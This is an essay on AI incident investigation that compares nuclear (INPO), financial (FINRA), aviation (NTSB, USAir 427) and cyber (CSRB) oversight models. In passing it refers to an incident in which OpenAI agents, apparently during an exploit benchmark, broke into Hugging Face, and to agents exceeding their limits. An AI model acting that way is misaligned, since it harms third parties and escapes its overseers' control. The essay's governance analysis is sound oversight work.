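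If an AI industry body gave a federal investigator its analysis of an incident on a promise of secrecy, a journalist probably could not get it through a Freedom of Information request. The promise would also discourage the investigator from publishing the analysis voluntarily. An investigator who wants the body's help should therefore agree with it in writing, before accepting any documents, that the findings and the evidence needed to understand them will be public. The investigator also cannot promise witnesses complete protection. NRC staff told GAO that they would release INPO's reports if a law required it, and INPO might have had to produce them under subpoena in a licensing case.

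### Whether AI companies would cooperate in the same way

Industry bodies such as INPO have an encouraging record. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both. They argue that similar groups could use frontier developers' expertise and money to address new risks. Nuclear utilities, however, had strong reasons to cooperate that frontier developers may not share.

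The utilities' strongest reason was fear of one another's accidents. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for a generation by provoking public anger and heavy regulation. An accident at a badly run company could therefore ruin a well-run company's prospects. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this situation.

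Frontier AI developers are less exposed to each other's accidents than nuclear utilities are. When the government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could switch to another company's model, whereas a household in 1979 could not switch to a different utility's reactor. An incident may therefore bring an AI company's competitors new business, though suspicion can also spread to them. Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that the White House soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A disaster that killed many people would presumably threaten the whole industry, but companies would have to act before it happened, and the utilities founded INPO only after an accident.

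Insurance gave the utilities a more immediate stake in one another's conduct. INPO sent its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored group that insured plants against property damage and the cost of buying replacement power. The insurers that covered nuclear companies' liability did not receive them. The blogger aashishreddy also points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, every reactor operator owes extra premiums after a major accident at anyone's plant.

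Frontier developers have no comparable pool, and ordinary insurers are unlikely to supply one soon. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyberattack insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that its insurers never developed the verification methods they needed to make customers reduce their risks. In an earlier article, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that AI companies will discount the cost of a catastrophe because they could never pay the damages. A law making frontier developers share the cost of each other's disasters would come closer to the nuclear arrangement, though he thinks it would amount to building a regulator out of private bargains between companies.

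INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, which could inspect plants, fine companies and compel them to produce documents. A utility that ignored its peers might have to deal with the government instead. The American testing centre, still called CAISI when Thomas wrote in July 2026, could not back an industry body in this way because it belonged to a standards agency that does not regulate anyone. Without the threat of government action, an AI company that disliked its peers' advice could leave the group.

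Competition for customers is perhaps the greatest difference. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices that state officials approved. A utility that lent an engineer to another lost some of that engineer's time but probably no sales. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and compete for the same engineers. Thomas argues that this competition already weakens safety at individual companies. He cites OpenAI's decision to shorten testing before release and Anthropic's explanation for dropping a safety commitment, which was that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

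Starting in the 1990s, many states let electricity producers compete, which gave plant owners more reason to keep their costs and operating methods from one another. INPO kept operating anyway. Competition may therefore do less harm to an established body, which already has habits and contracts, than to one that companies are trying to start.

An AI body would also be smaller than INPO. Thomas expects it to have perhaps a dozen members. Most of them would compete directly with any member that had an incident, and each would know that this member might be judging it the following year. That could make them lenient or vindictive, depending on how they were getting on. There is also less agreement in AI about what good practice looks like. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cautions that comparisons with established industries are imperfect because AI abilities change quickly and people disagree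 more about what a test should measure than they do about the airworthiness of an aircraft. An INPO evaluator can compare a plant with written standards, but a Google engineer visiting OpenAI might have little to compare it with except Google's own practices.

The closest AI equivalent of INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which in April 2026 included every major American frontier developer except xAI, now SpaceXAI. The Forum lists two initiatives, information-sharing and a fund for safety research. Thomas considers it a promising base for a regulator, but notes that it lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

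### The proposals for a supervised AI body

Fierce competitors can operate under a shared industry body if the law requires them to, as in American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must belong to it to trade. Industry fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, must approve FINRA's rules and can change them.

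Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body to start work before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. RAND has also sketched a version with voluntary membership, in which an industry group certifies companies that meet its security rules.

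These are mainly plans for testing models before release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes Google's version, in which companies would submit models up to 30 days beforehand for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Neither that paper nor Thomas specifies who would investigate an incident. The plans are still relevant to an inquiry because their designers had to decide where a company's employees could safely help regulate its competitors.

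Thomas would have permanent staff do the examining. He estimates that good engineers would cost about $1 million a year each, which the body could afford because it would collect a charge on computing power and would be free of government pay limits. Member companies would lend employees only to the committees that draft technical rules, which would be separate from the staff who audit companies. Nguyen and colleagues would also let companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, but organisations such as the research institute RAND would do the testing. In both designs, company employees contribute their expertise but do not decide whether a particular competitor has failed.

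Thomas's plan would give rivals a role in judging at one stage, when a company appeals a finding to the body's board, because some board members would come from the industry. Further appeals would go to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. In April he had proposed a seat for every company, but by July he preferred to have the companies elect a smaller number of representatives, partly so that no single company could push through rules that favoured it. A representative from a direct competitor would still have a conflict of interest in an appeal about an incident, and would need to stand aside.

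Nguyen and colleagues doubt that board seats alone are enough. They compare an industry-funded regulator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They want funding from outside the industry for writing the safety standards. They also point out that a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. That objection applies equally to a team of rival experts holding records from several companies.

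Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary government regulator the same high salaries and quick procedures. He doubts it would, because it has never done so but has repeatedly created supervised industry bodies. His full plan would need legislation, including an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

### What an industry body could do in an inquiry

The best reason to use an industry body is that it can prepare before an incident. Its members could agree on a list of available specialists who have signed confidentiality terms and declared their shareholdings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and its outside investigators did not settle their terms until about two weeks after the attack ended. A prepared team could have started sooner and included more than three people.

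A larger team would still have faced the same missing records unless membership also guaranteed access. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each company make a single commitment of money and model access for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. They would include unreleased internal models. That would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if the company had kept it usable.

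AI companies could adopt INPO's method of circulating lessons more easily than its evaluations. Agents from several companies have set up improvised message boards, so a confidential warning about the first case could have helped the other companies look for the same behaviour. Such a warning need only describe the behaviour and the records to check for it. That reveals far less than a full incident report, and nobody has to decide who was at fault. The lead investigator should receive each warning at the same time as the companies and publish its own version, as GAO recommended for the NRC, so that the public does not depend on the industry to learn of known dangers.

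An industry body is much less suitable for deciding what caused an incident or whether the affected developer was careless. Its members compete, but they share an interest in light regulation, and it would tend to keep its reports secret. Nuclear utilities supervised one another seriously because of conditions that are mostly absent in AI. Compulsory membership and a strong government supervisor could make up for some of the missing conditions, but until both exist, the body should supply people and information to a public investigator who reaches the conclusions.

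Even then, the body could influence the result through the people it chose to send. The affected developer would be a member and might help fund the body, and the other members could prefer to send someone tactful. American air accident investigators have more control over who takes part, because they decide which companies may join.

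## Letting the investigator choose the experts: the aviation model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, decides for itself which companies may help. It recommends changes but has no power to regulate. After an air crash, it borrows engineers from the companies involved, under the party system. It can also appoint outside advisers. After the 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427, a panel of advisers suggested a test that got the stalled investigation moving again. Because the party system normally leaves out competitors of the company whose product failed, the advisory panel is the closer model for using rival experts.

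### Who may be a party

The NTSB borrows staff because it has few of its own. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation of the agency, reports that it has fewer than 100 aviation investigators and a budget that has barely grown since the late 1990s.

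The investigator in charge of a crash names the parties to the investigation. Under the federal rule, 49 CFR 831.11 (FindLaw's copy, as it stood in January 2025), an organisation can be named only if the accident involved its employees, functions, activities or products and it can supply qualified technical staff. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part. The usual parties are the airline, the aircraft maker, the makers of important components and the unions.

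An uninvolved competitor fails the first condition. If a Boeing aircraft crashed and nothing made or done by Airbus played a part, the rule would give the investigator no basis for making Airbus a party, even though Airbus engineers know a great deal about rudders. Being a competitor doesn't disqualify a company. If aircraft from two rival airlines collided, both airlines could be parties and would work side by side.

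The rule also bars a party from sending anyone who holds a legal position or represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Where practicable, a party should not send anyone directly involved in the accident, so an airline would send an engineer who had not serviced the aircraft that crashed.

### What parties sign, see and do

Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The signer promises to follow the NTSB's directions, to withhold no relevant information from it, and to take part in order to help the safety investigation rather than prepare for a lawsuit. The signer also agrees that, in a lawsuit over the accident, neither they nor their employer will claim legal privilege for records received through the investigation.

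The investigator in charge then divides the work among groups, such as one for the aircraft's systems and another for the crew's performance. An NTSB employee chairs each group, and a party joins only the groups where its knowledge is useful. The NTSB almost never lets a party send an outside consultant to a group, because it invites parties for what they know about their own products and operations.

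Group members examine wreckage and records together and write their findings in shared notes. Every member signs the notes before leaving the site. A member who disagrees signs anyway and writes the objection beside the disputed passage, so a company cannot hold up the record by refusing to sign. The group's chair later turns the notes into a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy and the NTSB publishes.

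The rule lets the NTSB share information that one party considers proprietary with the other parties, while protecting its confidentiality as far as possible. Representatives need the investigator's permission to pass what they learn to colleagues outside the inquiry, and a party that breaks the rules can lose its status. But the limit on sharing within the company normally ends when the fact-finding does. That makes sense for a manufacturer, which needs the facts to repair its own product, and the NTSB counts quick repairs among the system's advantages. An expert from a rival AI company would need a much longer restriction.

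NTSB staff analyse the evidence without the parties, though the parties may submit proposed findings, which the agency makes public. The agency's board then debates the final report at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak. Until the board adopts the report, the parties may not comment publicly on the likely cause.

### Conflicts of interest among the parties

Almost everyone who helps under this system has something to lose. Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had chaired the committee overseeing the NTSB, defended the system for this reason in Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999). A manufacturer would like the crew to be at fault and the pilots' union would like it to be the aircraft, so each has to convince the other in a group led by an NTSB investigator. Mineta could not recall a party ever withholding information.

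Companies have sometimes withheld information from crash investigators, or at least appeared to. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning units close to the centre fuel tank had helped create flammable vapour. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on the question. It did have one, but acknowledged and released it only after three years, when a Senate subcommittee chairman and the GAO had become involved. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. During the inquiry into the 1991 crash of a United Airlines 737 in Colorado, key rudder parts went missing for months before they turned up at a United facility. The NTSB thought that was an honest mistake, but it publicly criticised Boeing and United for finding another 737 with rudder trouble and testing it before telling the agency.

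Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party members, told Salon that delays, shadings and misleading statements happened "all the time". By then he worked in private practice, and the article's other main critic, Terry O'Reilly, represented victims' families, so both had interests of their own. O'Reilly wanted the families' experts admitted as parties. Opponents replied that the NTSB's job is to find out what happened, not who should pay. Congress has barred lawyers from using the NTSB's statement of probable cause in court, though they can use the facts in its reports.

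The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked RAND to examine the agency. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an inquiry's integrity or appear to. It recommended strengthening the system and warned that poor training, equipment and facilities also threatened the agency's ability to lead. Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, had told Congress that NTSB staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, compared with 42 in the industry. Overworked investigators have less time to check what a party's engineers report.

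Days before the study came out, Lebow said that the NTSB should keep the party system but rely on it less, by drawing on experts from the Air Force, NASA and universities. She did not list competing manufacturers. Aviation has large public institutions whose engineers design, fly and test aircraft, so an investigator can often find someone with the right knowledge and no stake in the result. No public body trains frontier AI models on a comparable scale. Someone investigating an AI incident who followed Lebow's advice would run out of such experts much sooner, especially on questions about training.

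### The crash of USAir Flight 427

On 8 September 1994 a Boeing 737-300 approaching Pittsburgh rolled out of control and hit the ground, killing all 132 people on board. It had just flown through turbulent air left by another airliner, but that was not enough to explain the crash. Investigators suspected the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right. The flight recorder had not tracked the rudder's position, so they had to infer it from the aircraft's other movements. Boeing blamed the pilots, while their union blamed the aircraft.

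A hydraulic device called the power control unit, which Parker Hannifin made for Boeing, moved the rudder. It contained a valve with two sliding parts, one within the other, which directed fluid to push the rudder left or right. If one slide jammed, the other was supposed to compensate, which mattered because the 737 had only one main unit for its rudder, with a weaker standby. When investigators took the accident unit apart, they found no marks to suggest a jam.

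In January 1996, after many failed leads, the NTSB formed an independent panel to review its systems group's work and suggest anything the group had missed. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the final report on the crash, lists the six members by affiliation: one each from NASA, the FAA and the Air Force, two from companies that made hydraulic components, and an independent consultant on safety and reliability. The report does not name them or indicate whether the two companies competed with Parker Hannifin.

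In *Probable Cause*, Bill Adair, a newspaper reporter with unusual access to the inquiry, gives some of the missing details about the panel. He identifies one member as Ralph Vick, a 67-year-old engineer with 25 patents who had designed dozens of valves and had once worked for Bendix, another supplier of hydraulic valves. The panel's chairman worked for Canyon Engineering, a small hydraulics company in California.

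The panel met in Washington on 8 February 1996. The NTSB gave the members its completed factual reports, test data and hearing transcripts, and its plans for further tests. According to Adair, Vick remembered a thermal shock test from about 30 years earlier, when Bendix was bidding to supply a valve for Boeing's new 747. Technicians had frozen Bendix's prototype and injected it with hot fluid, and the valve stuck for a few seconds. Bendix adjusted the design and the next version passed. Vick wondered whether the USAir valve had stuck in the same way, so he sketched a test and gave the sketch to Greg Phillips, the NTSB investigator who led the systems group.

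The NTSB report traces the idea to a different source, a panel member who had worked on a military fighter with a similar control unit. One of the fighters had crashed during early test flights after hot fluid entered a cold unit and made its inner parts expand and jam. Two members may have made the same suggestion, or one may have had both experiences. In either account, the idea came from someone who had seen a similar device fail outside Boeing.

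Investigators had not tried thermal shock because nothing on the cockpit recording suggested that a hydraulic pump had overheated, and the 737's valve had passed a thermal shock test in the 1960s. Jean McGrew, Boeing's chief engineer for the 737, said the aircraft would meet those conditions only if it flew to the moon. Phillips agreed to the test anyway.

### Testing the valve

The first tests began on 26 August 1996 at Canyon Engineering, because the panel's chairman worked there. The company lacked the sophisticated equipment that Boeing and Parker Hannifin had, so the team put the control unit in a picnic cooler with holes cut for the pipes. To check the method, they tested a new unit from the factory before the one from the crash.

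Both units worked normally under the conditions that investigators thought a 737 might meet in flight, including a simulated overheated pump. In a final, deliberately extreme test, the team cooled each unit to about −40°F (−40°C) with no fluid passing through it, then injected fluid at 170°F (77°C). The new unit kept working. The accident unit handled three commands, then stuck for about five seconds at the end of the fourth, with the rudder control fully to the left. It stuck again when the team repeated the test.

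The crude cooler made the temperatures hard to control, and an operator had accidentally deleted the data. Boeing's team objected that the conditions were unrealistic and might have damaged the valve. The next morning Phillips took the unit to Parker Hannifin, where technicians dismantled it and found no scratches. This answered Boeing's concern about damage, but it also meant that the lack of marks after the crash could no longer rule out a jam.

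The group repeated the tests in October at a Boeing laboratory in Seattle, with better cooling and data recording. The accident unit jammed again, but the new one did not. A few days later, a Boeing engineer, Ed Kikta, noticed unexpected dips in charts of the fluid flow. He worked out that when the outer slide jammed, the inner slide had travelled too far because the links that pushed it had bent slightly, letting it line up with the wrong holes. A pilot who pressed the left pedal could therefore send the rudder to the right, though nobody watching the tests had noticed a reversal.

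Parker Hannifin confirmed Kikta's result. In November the NTSB used a tool to jam the outer slides of three units at different positions. The NTSB measured how far from neutral a slide had to be, as a share of its full travel, before the unit stalled or reversed.

| Control unit | Jam position that caused a stall or reversal, extending | Jam position that caused a stall or reversal, retracting |
|---|---|---|
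| New from the factory | 38% | 54% |
| USAir Flight 427 | 12% | 41% |
| Eastwind Flight 517, a 737 that had rudder trouble in flight | 17% | 30% |

A lower figure means a smaller displacement could cause trouble. The USAir unit was the most vulnerable in one direction and the Eastwind unit in the other. The USAir valve's parts also fitted together more tightly than those of the other two, though still within the specification for new valves.

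### What Boeing told whom

On the night of 29 October 1996, Boeing engineers rigged a new 737 to simulate the jam. A test pilot stamped on the right pedal, and the rudder swung the wrong way. The next day Boeing told the FAA it had found a problem and asked for 24 hours to decide what to do. On 31 October about ten Boeing officials explained the finding to the FAA at its office near Seattle.

That same day, the NTSB's lead investigator, Tom Haueter, held a progress meeting in Pittsburgh with all the parties. Phillips reviewed the thermal tests without knowing what Kikta had found. Boeing's coordinator attended but did not mention the finding, according to Adair. That evening two Boeing officials called Haueter's superior. On 1 November the FAA briefed the NTSB, and Boeing sent an alert to every airline that flew the 737.

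Boeing had good reason to go to the FAA quickly, because the FAA can order changes to aircraft and the NTSB cannot. There was less obvious reason to make the NTSB wait. The current rule requires a party to tell the investigator about any review of its own procedures prompted by the accident, and to hand over the findings, but only "in a timely manner". An investigator of AI incidents could instead require an affected developer to notify the regulator and the investigator at the same time.

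Hall saw the discovery as proof that the party system worked, because Boeing had reported a flaw that cost well over $100 million to correct. O'Reilly answered that the public should not have to depend on a defendant's good faith. Both had a point. A Boeing engineer found the most damaging fact in the inquiry, which is a strong argument against keeping company experts out. But he found it in data from a test that Boeing had thought pointless, and Boeing then chose when to tell the investigators.

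### How the NTSB reached its own answer

AVweb's *USAir 427* summarises the three parties' 1997 submissions, which closely followed their interests. The pilots' union blamed a jammed valve. The airline also blamed the rudder, as well as Boeing's failure to warn operators that below a certain speed the pilots could not counter a full rudder deflection. Boeing argued that there was too little evidence to explain why the rudder moved, and that investigators had to consider whether a pilot had pressed the pedal.

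Throughout the inquiry, the NTSB had been developing ways to check the parties' claims. When Boeing estimated the rudder's movements from the flight recorder data, the NTSB reviewed the method and then wrote its own programs to test the results. It still relied on Boeing's models of how the 737 flies, but used its own equations to convert the predicted forces into movement. It kept the technique for later inquiries. To assess the pilots' state of mind, which the parties also disputed, the NTSB asked three outside specialists to study the voices and breathing on the cockpit recording. They came from NASA, a US Navy medical laboratory and the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents for several former Soviet states.

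On 24 March 1999, four and a half years after the crash, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because the valve's outer slide had jammed. It did not claim to have proved that thermal shock caused the jam. On a test flight in December 1996, the valve's housing measured 35°F (2°C) at 35,000 feet, and the fluid entering it was about as cold. The August test had used a temperature difference of up to 180°F (100°C) between the fluid and the housing. Even a valve that Boeing picked for its exceptionally tight fit jammed only when the difference reached 145°F (81°C).

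The test the panel suggested was valuable even though it did not recreate what happened over Pittsburgh. It made the valve jam while instruments were recording, which exposed a second fault that nobody had been looking for.

### What Vick's part does and doesn't support

Only a competitor's staff are likely to have the kind of knowledge Vick had. Companies rarely publish tests their prototypes failed, and the engineers who designed the successful 737 valve might never have seen one stick in this way. A frontier developer's engineers likewise know about unpublished training runs that went wrong, and one of them might recognise another company's problem from a brief description.

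Vick's circumstances were unusually favourable, though. By 1996 the test he remembered was 30 years old, Bendix had nothing obvious left to protect, and he may have had no commercial interest in whether Parker Hannifin's valve was to blame. Hydraulic valves had also changed slowly enough for a 1960s test to remain relevant. AI training methods change within months, so an engineer who left a frontier developer long enough ago to have no stake may know too little about current systems, while someone who left last year would be more useful but less independent.

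Trade secrecy would also limit what a current employee could say. The most helpful thing a rival expert could offer is often an account of their own employer's failures, which the employer probably considers a trade secret. An investigator should therefore ask the rival company in advance what its expert may reveal, rather than leave the expert to decide during a meeting.

One successful panel is also weak evidence that such panels usually work. People remember Vick's suggestion because it proved useful. The same panel helped with tests on dirty fluid and broken cables that did not explain the crash, and other inquiries may have convened experts who added nothing. A bad suggestion would have done little harm here, however, because the NTSB could run the test and look at the result without trusting, or even knowing, Vick's opinion of Parker Hannifin's work.

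Investigators can take the same approach to many AI failures. An expert can propose an experiment or a search of the records, and the investigator's staff can carry it out. The panel's work would then produce evidence that anyone with access could check. An opinion that the affected developer had been careless would be much harder to check, and it should not come from a competitor's expert.

### Applying the aviation model to an AI incident

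If the NTSB's rule had governed the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and Hugging Face would both have qualified as parties, and the creators of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, might have too. Google and Anthropic would not have qualified unless one of their products had been involved. A rival could qualify in other cases, for example if an agent running on one company's model used another company's software to cause the harm. The rival would then take part in the investigation while its own conduct was being examined.

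OpenAI and Hugging Face would have had opposing interests of the kind Mineta described. OpenAI could have pointed to weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences, and Hugging Face to weaknesses in the controls on OpenAI's agents. Hearing from both would have given the investigator a useful check on the account of the break-in at Hugging Face, without involving a rival. It would have helped less in explaining how training produced the behaviour, because Hugging Face had no knowledge of OpenAI's training records. An advisory panel would fill that gap, and would include a rival's current employee only as a last resort.

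The panel should stay outside the working groups, as the Flight 427 panel largely did. That panel's members reviewed the systems group's work and joined some of its tests, but the group's chairman decided what to do with their advice. An AI panel could likewise work from selected records. The Flight 427 inquiry held an important test at a panel member's company, Canyon Engineering, and the poor equipment there gave Boeing an easy reason to question the result. An AI panel should avoid this, because the affected developer would also question a rival's motives if the rival's laboratory hosted the test.

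The investigator needs control of the evidence, no matter who carries out a test. Phillips kept the control unit in a locked case and took it to his hotel room each night so that nobody could tamper with it. The equivalent for an AI system is to obtain a complete copy of the model and its records before the affected developer changes or deletes anything. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not get a complete copy of either.

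The larger difficulty is that the party system depends on powers no American AI investigator has. The NTSB seldom issues subpoenas, but companies know that it can. Parties sign the NTSB's terms, whereas METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate theirs with OpenAI. The NTSB also puts its own employee in charge of every group. A panel cannot replace those employees, because someone in government has to understand the advice well enough to reject it. Even CAISI could probably supply a few group leaders for one inquiry, but it would struggle with several at once.

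The agency has also proposed a role for other manufacturers after an investigation ends. In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain*, its report on Flight 427, it recommended that the FAA convene an engineering board to test the whole 737 rudder system for hidden faults. The board was to include Boeing, other appropriate manufacturers, government experts and academics, and the FAA was to publish the results. Competitors may be easier to include at this stage, because the inquiry has already determined the cause and the board's task is to make the product safer.

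### Sharing safety data between accidents

Competing airlines and manufacturers also work together on safety outside the NTSB's accident inquiries. Government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the late 1990s. Its members include airlines, unions, regulators and competing aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus. They study past accidents and warning signs, identify the hazards most likely to kill people and agree on measures to reduce them. Companies adopt most of the measures voluntarily, and CAST tracks the results.

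Much of the data comes from a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA started in 2007. Airlines contribute recordings from ordinary flights and reports in which staff describe their own mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, removes identifying details, combines the data with other sources and looks for patterns. An airline can compare its rate of badly judged landing approaches, for example, with the rate for all participants, but it cannot look up a named competitor's rate. Neither programme determines why a particular aircraft crashed or who was to blame, so contributors have less reason to hide their mistakes.

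This arrangement would suit the question of whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern. Each frontier developer could send a neutral body its records of agents exceeding their limits, and the body could look for patterns without showing any developer another's data. Averages conceal each airline's figures fairly well because there are dozens of airlines, but with only five or six AI companies, each could subtract its own figures and make a good guess at the rest, especially after a well-publicised incident. Instead of averages, the body could publish a description of each type of failure and state only whether more than one company had reported it.

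## Choosing who may take part

The NTSB's rule determines which companies may send staff. Someone investigating an AI incident who asks a rival company for help must also choose which of its employees to accept, because their stakes in the result can differ greatly. One engineer may study safety and own a few shares, while another may run the product that competes with the affected developer's.

The Cyber Safety Review Board is a well-documented American attempt to screen individuals. The Department of Homeland Security set up this panel of officials and industry experts in 2022 to study serious cyber incidents. The European Union has chosen a stricter rule for AI.

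### What an expert should disclose

Before showing an expert any evidence, the investigator should find out who employs them and who else pays them, including consulting clients and research funders. An academic's job title doesn't show whether they have a grant from a frontier developer. The investigator should also ask about shares, including stock that a company has promised but not yet handed over, which can be worth more than a salary.

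Job duties matter because someone who plans releases or sets prices could use a competitor's plans immediately, while a researcher who studies model behaviour has less opportunity to. Recent job changes show whether the expert might be judging their own former team, or an employer they left on bad terms. Job offers are the easiest tie to miss because talks can begin during an inquiry, so the expert should have to report any approach about a job until the investigator publishes the findings.

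Some ties should bar a person from any role except witness. Others should only bar the person from judging, which means deciding what caused the incident or whether the affected developer was at fault. The table suggests a restriction for each tie. Its one-year limit follows federal ethics rules, which generally treat an official's employer of the past year as a possible conflict. If a person has several ties, the strictest row applies.

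| Tie | May advise the investigator? | May judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the affected developer, or helped build the system that failed | No, witness only | No |
| Sets prices, plans releases or handles sales for a rival | No | No |
| Is discussing a job with the affected developer or a rival | Not until the talks end | No |
| Does technical work for a rival | Yes, with limited access to evidence | No |
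| Owns shares in the affected developer or a rival | Yes, after disclosing them | Only after selling them |
| Left the affected developer or a rival within the past year | Yes, except on the work of their former team | No |
| Left earlier and kept no shares | Yes | Yes, after disclosing the old job |

### How the Cyber Safety Review Board screened its members

The Board had 15 unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, according to ProPublica. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired it, described its rules in a podcast interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). Private members served as individuals and could not tell their employers what they learned. They had to report all their assets, shares and sources of income to DHS. The department's career ethics lawyers checked each member for conflicts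 of interest at the start of each review.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which managed the Board, published the grounds for recusal in a Q&A titled *Cyber Safety Review Board*. Members had to recuse themselves if a review examined the products of their employer or its competitors, or if they had a financial interest in the matter. They could also recuse themselves from only part of a review.

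DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft law to make the Board permanent, would have barred private members from taking a substantial part in any matter in which their employer had a financial interest. Lawyers could argue at length about whether Google has a financial interest in a report on Microsoft. The Board's existing rule avoids this argument by naming competitors, and an AI inquiry should do the same.

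The draft also let private members recommend a subpoena and present supporting information, but only federal members could then discuss the recommendation and vote on it. Similarly, a rival's expert in an AI inquiry could tell the investigator which training records probably exist, and the investigator would decide whether to demand them.

Under the draft, the homeland security secretary could have invited extra people to join a single review, but the detailed disclosure requirements covered only appointed members. The secretary would have had only a general duty to manage other participants' conflicts of interest. This gap would matter more in AI, because a rival's expert would probably join an inquiry as a temporary participant. The disclosure rules for AI inquiries should therefore cover temporary participants explicitly.

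### The review of the Microsoft breach

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft used to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's system meant the key could open almost any account on its Exchange Online email service. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

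DHS announced a review on 11 August 2023, and the Board completed it in just over seven months. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair and a senior security executive at Google, recused herself because Google competes directly with Microsoft. Two other private-sector members also recused themselves, as did two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. ProPublica reports that colleagues from the same agencies replaced the officials and that DHS declined to explain the officials' recusals.

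That left eight officials and four private members. The private members worked for a think tank, a bank, a telecoms company's security research centre and a non-profit security organisation, so none worked for a major cloud company.

The Board still drew on the knowledge of Microsoft's competitors. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists 20 organisations that gave evidence, including the cloud providers Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and IBM, as well as Microsoft, security companies and government agencies. Silvers said the Board could ask the cloud companies about security practices they had not made public.

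The competitors' evidence influenced the Board's conclusion that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. One of the Board's seven reasons was that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. For example, the Board advised cloud companies to replace signing keys frequently and automatically, whereas Microsoft had paused its manual replacements in 2021 and left a key from 2016 in use. Competitors helped to show what good practice was, but they did not decide whether Microsoft had fallen short of it.

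The competitors had a reason to describe their own security favorably, and the Board had no power to demand their records. It recommended that CISA check every year which security practices the major cloud companies follow, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. Anyone investigating an AI incident should make a similar check before relying on a comparison with competitors.

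Other findings required persistence from the Board but no help from competitors. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the hackers got the key.

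Recusal was especially valuable when the Board made recommendations. The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved. Competitors would have welcomed a delay in new features, so if a Google executive had signed the advice, Microsoft could have dismissed it as an attempt to slow a rival. Microsoft instead said it would carry out all the Board's recommendations.

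### Complaints about the Board

Recusal did not satisfy Microsoft. At a House hearing on the report, its president, Brad Smith, called it a mistake to put a company's competitors on a board reviewing that company. He warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. Google's executive had taken no part in this review, so he was objecting to her membership of the Board. A recused member remains a colleague of the people writing the report and may work with them on the next one. An AI inquiry can reduce this problem by recruiting a new group for each incident.

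Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, objected in March 2025 that the public could not see how DHS chose members of the Cyber Safety Review Board or decided on recusals. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he feared that people in industry might court CISA's director, who appointed members, for a chance to investigate their competitors. He also thought companies might withhold information from a board made up of competitors, and he opposed giving it subpoena power while these concerns remained.

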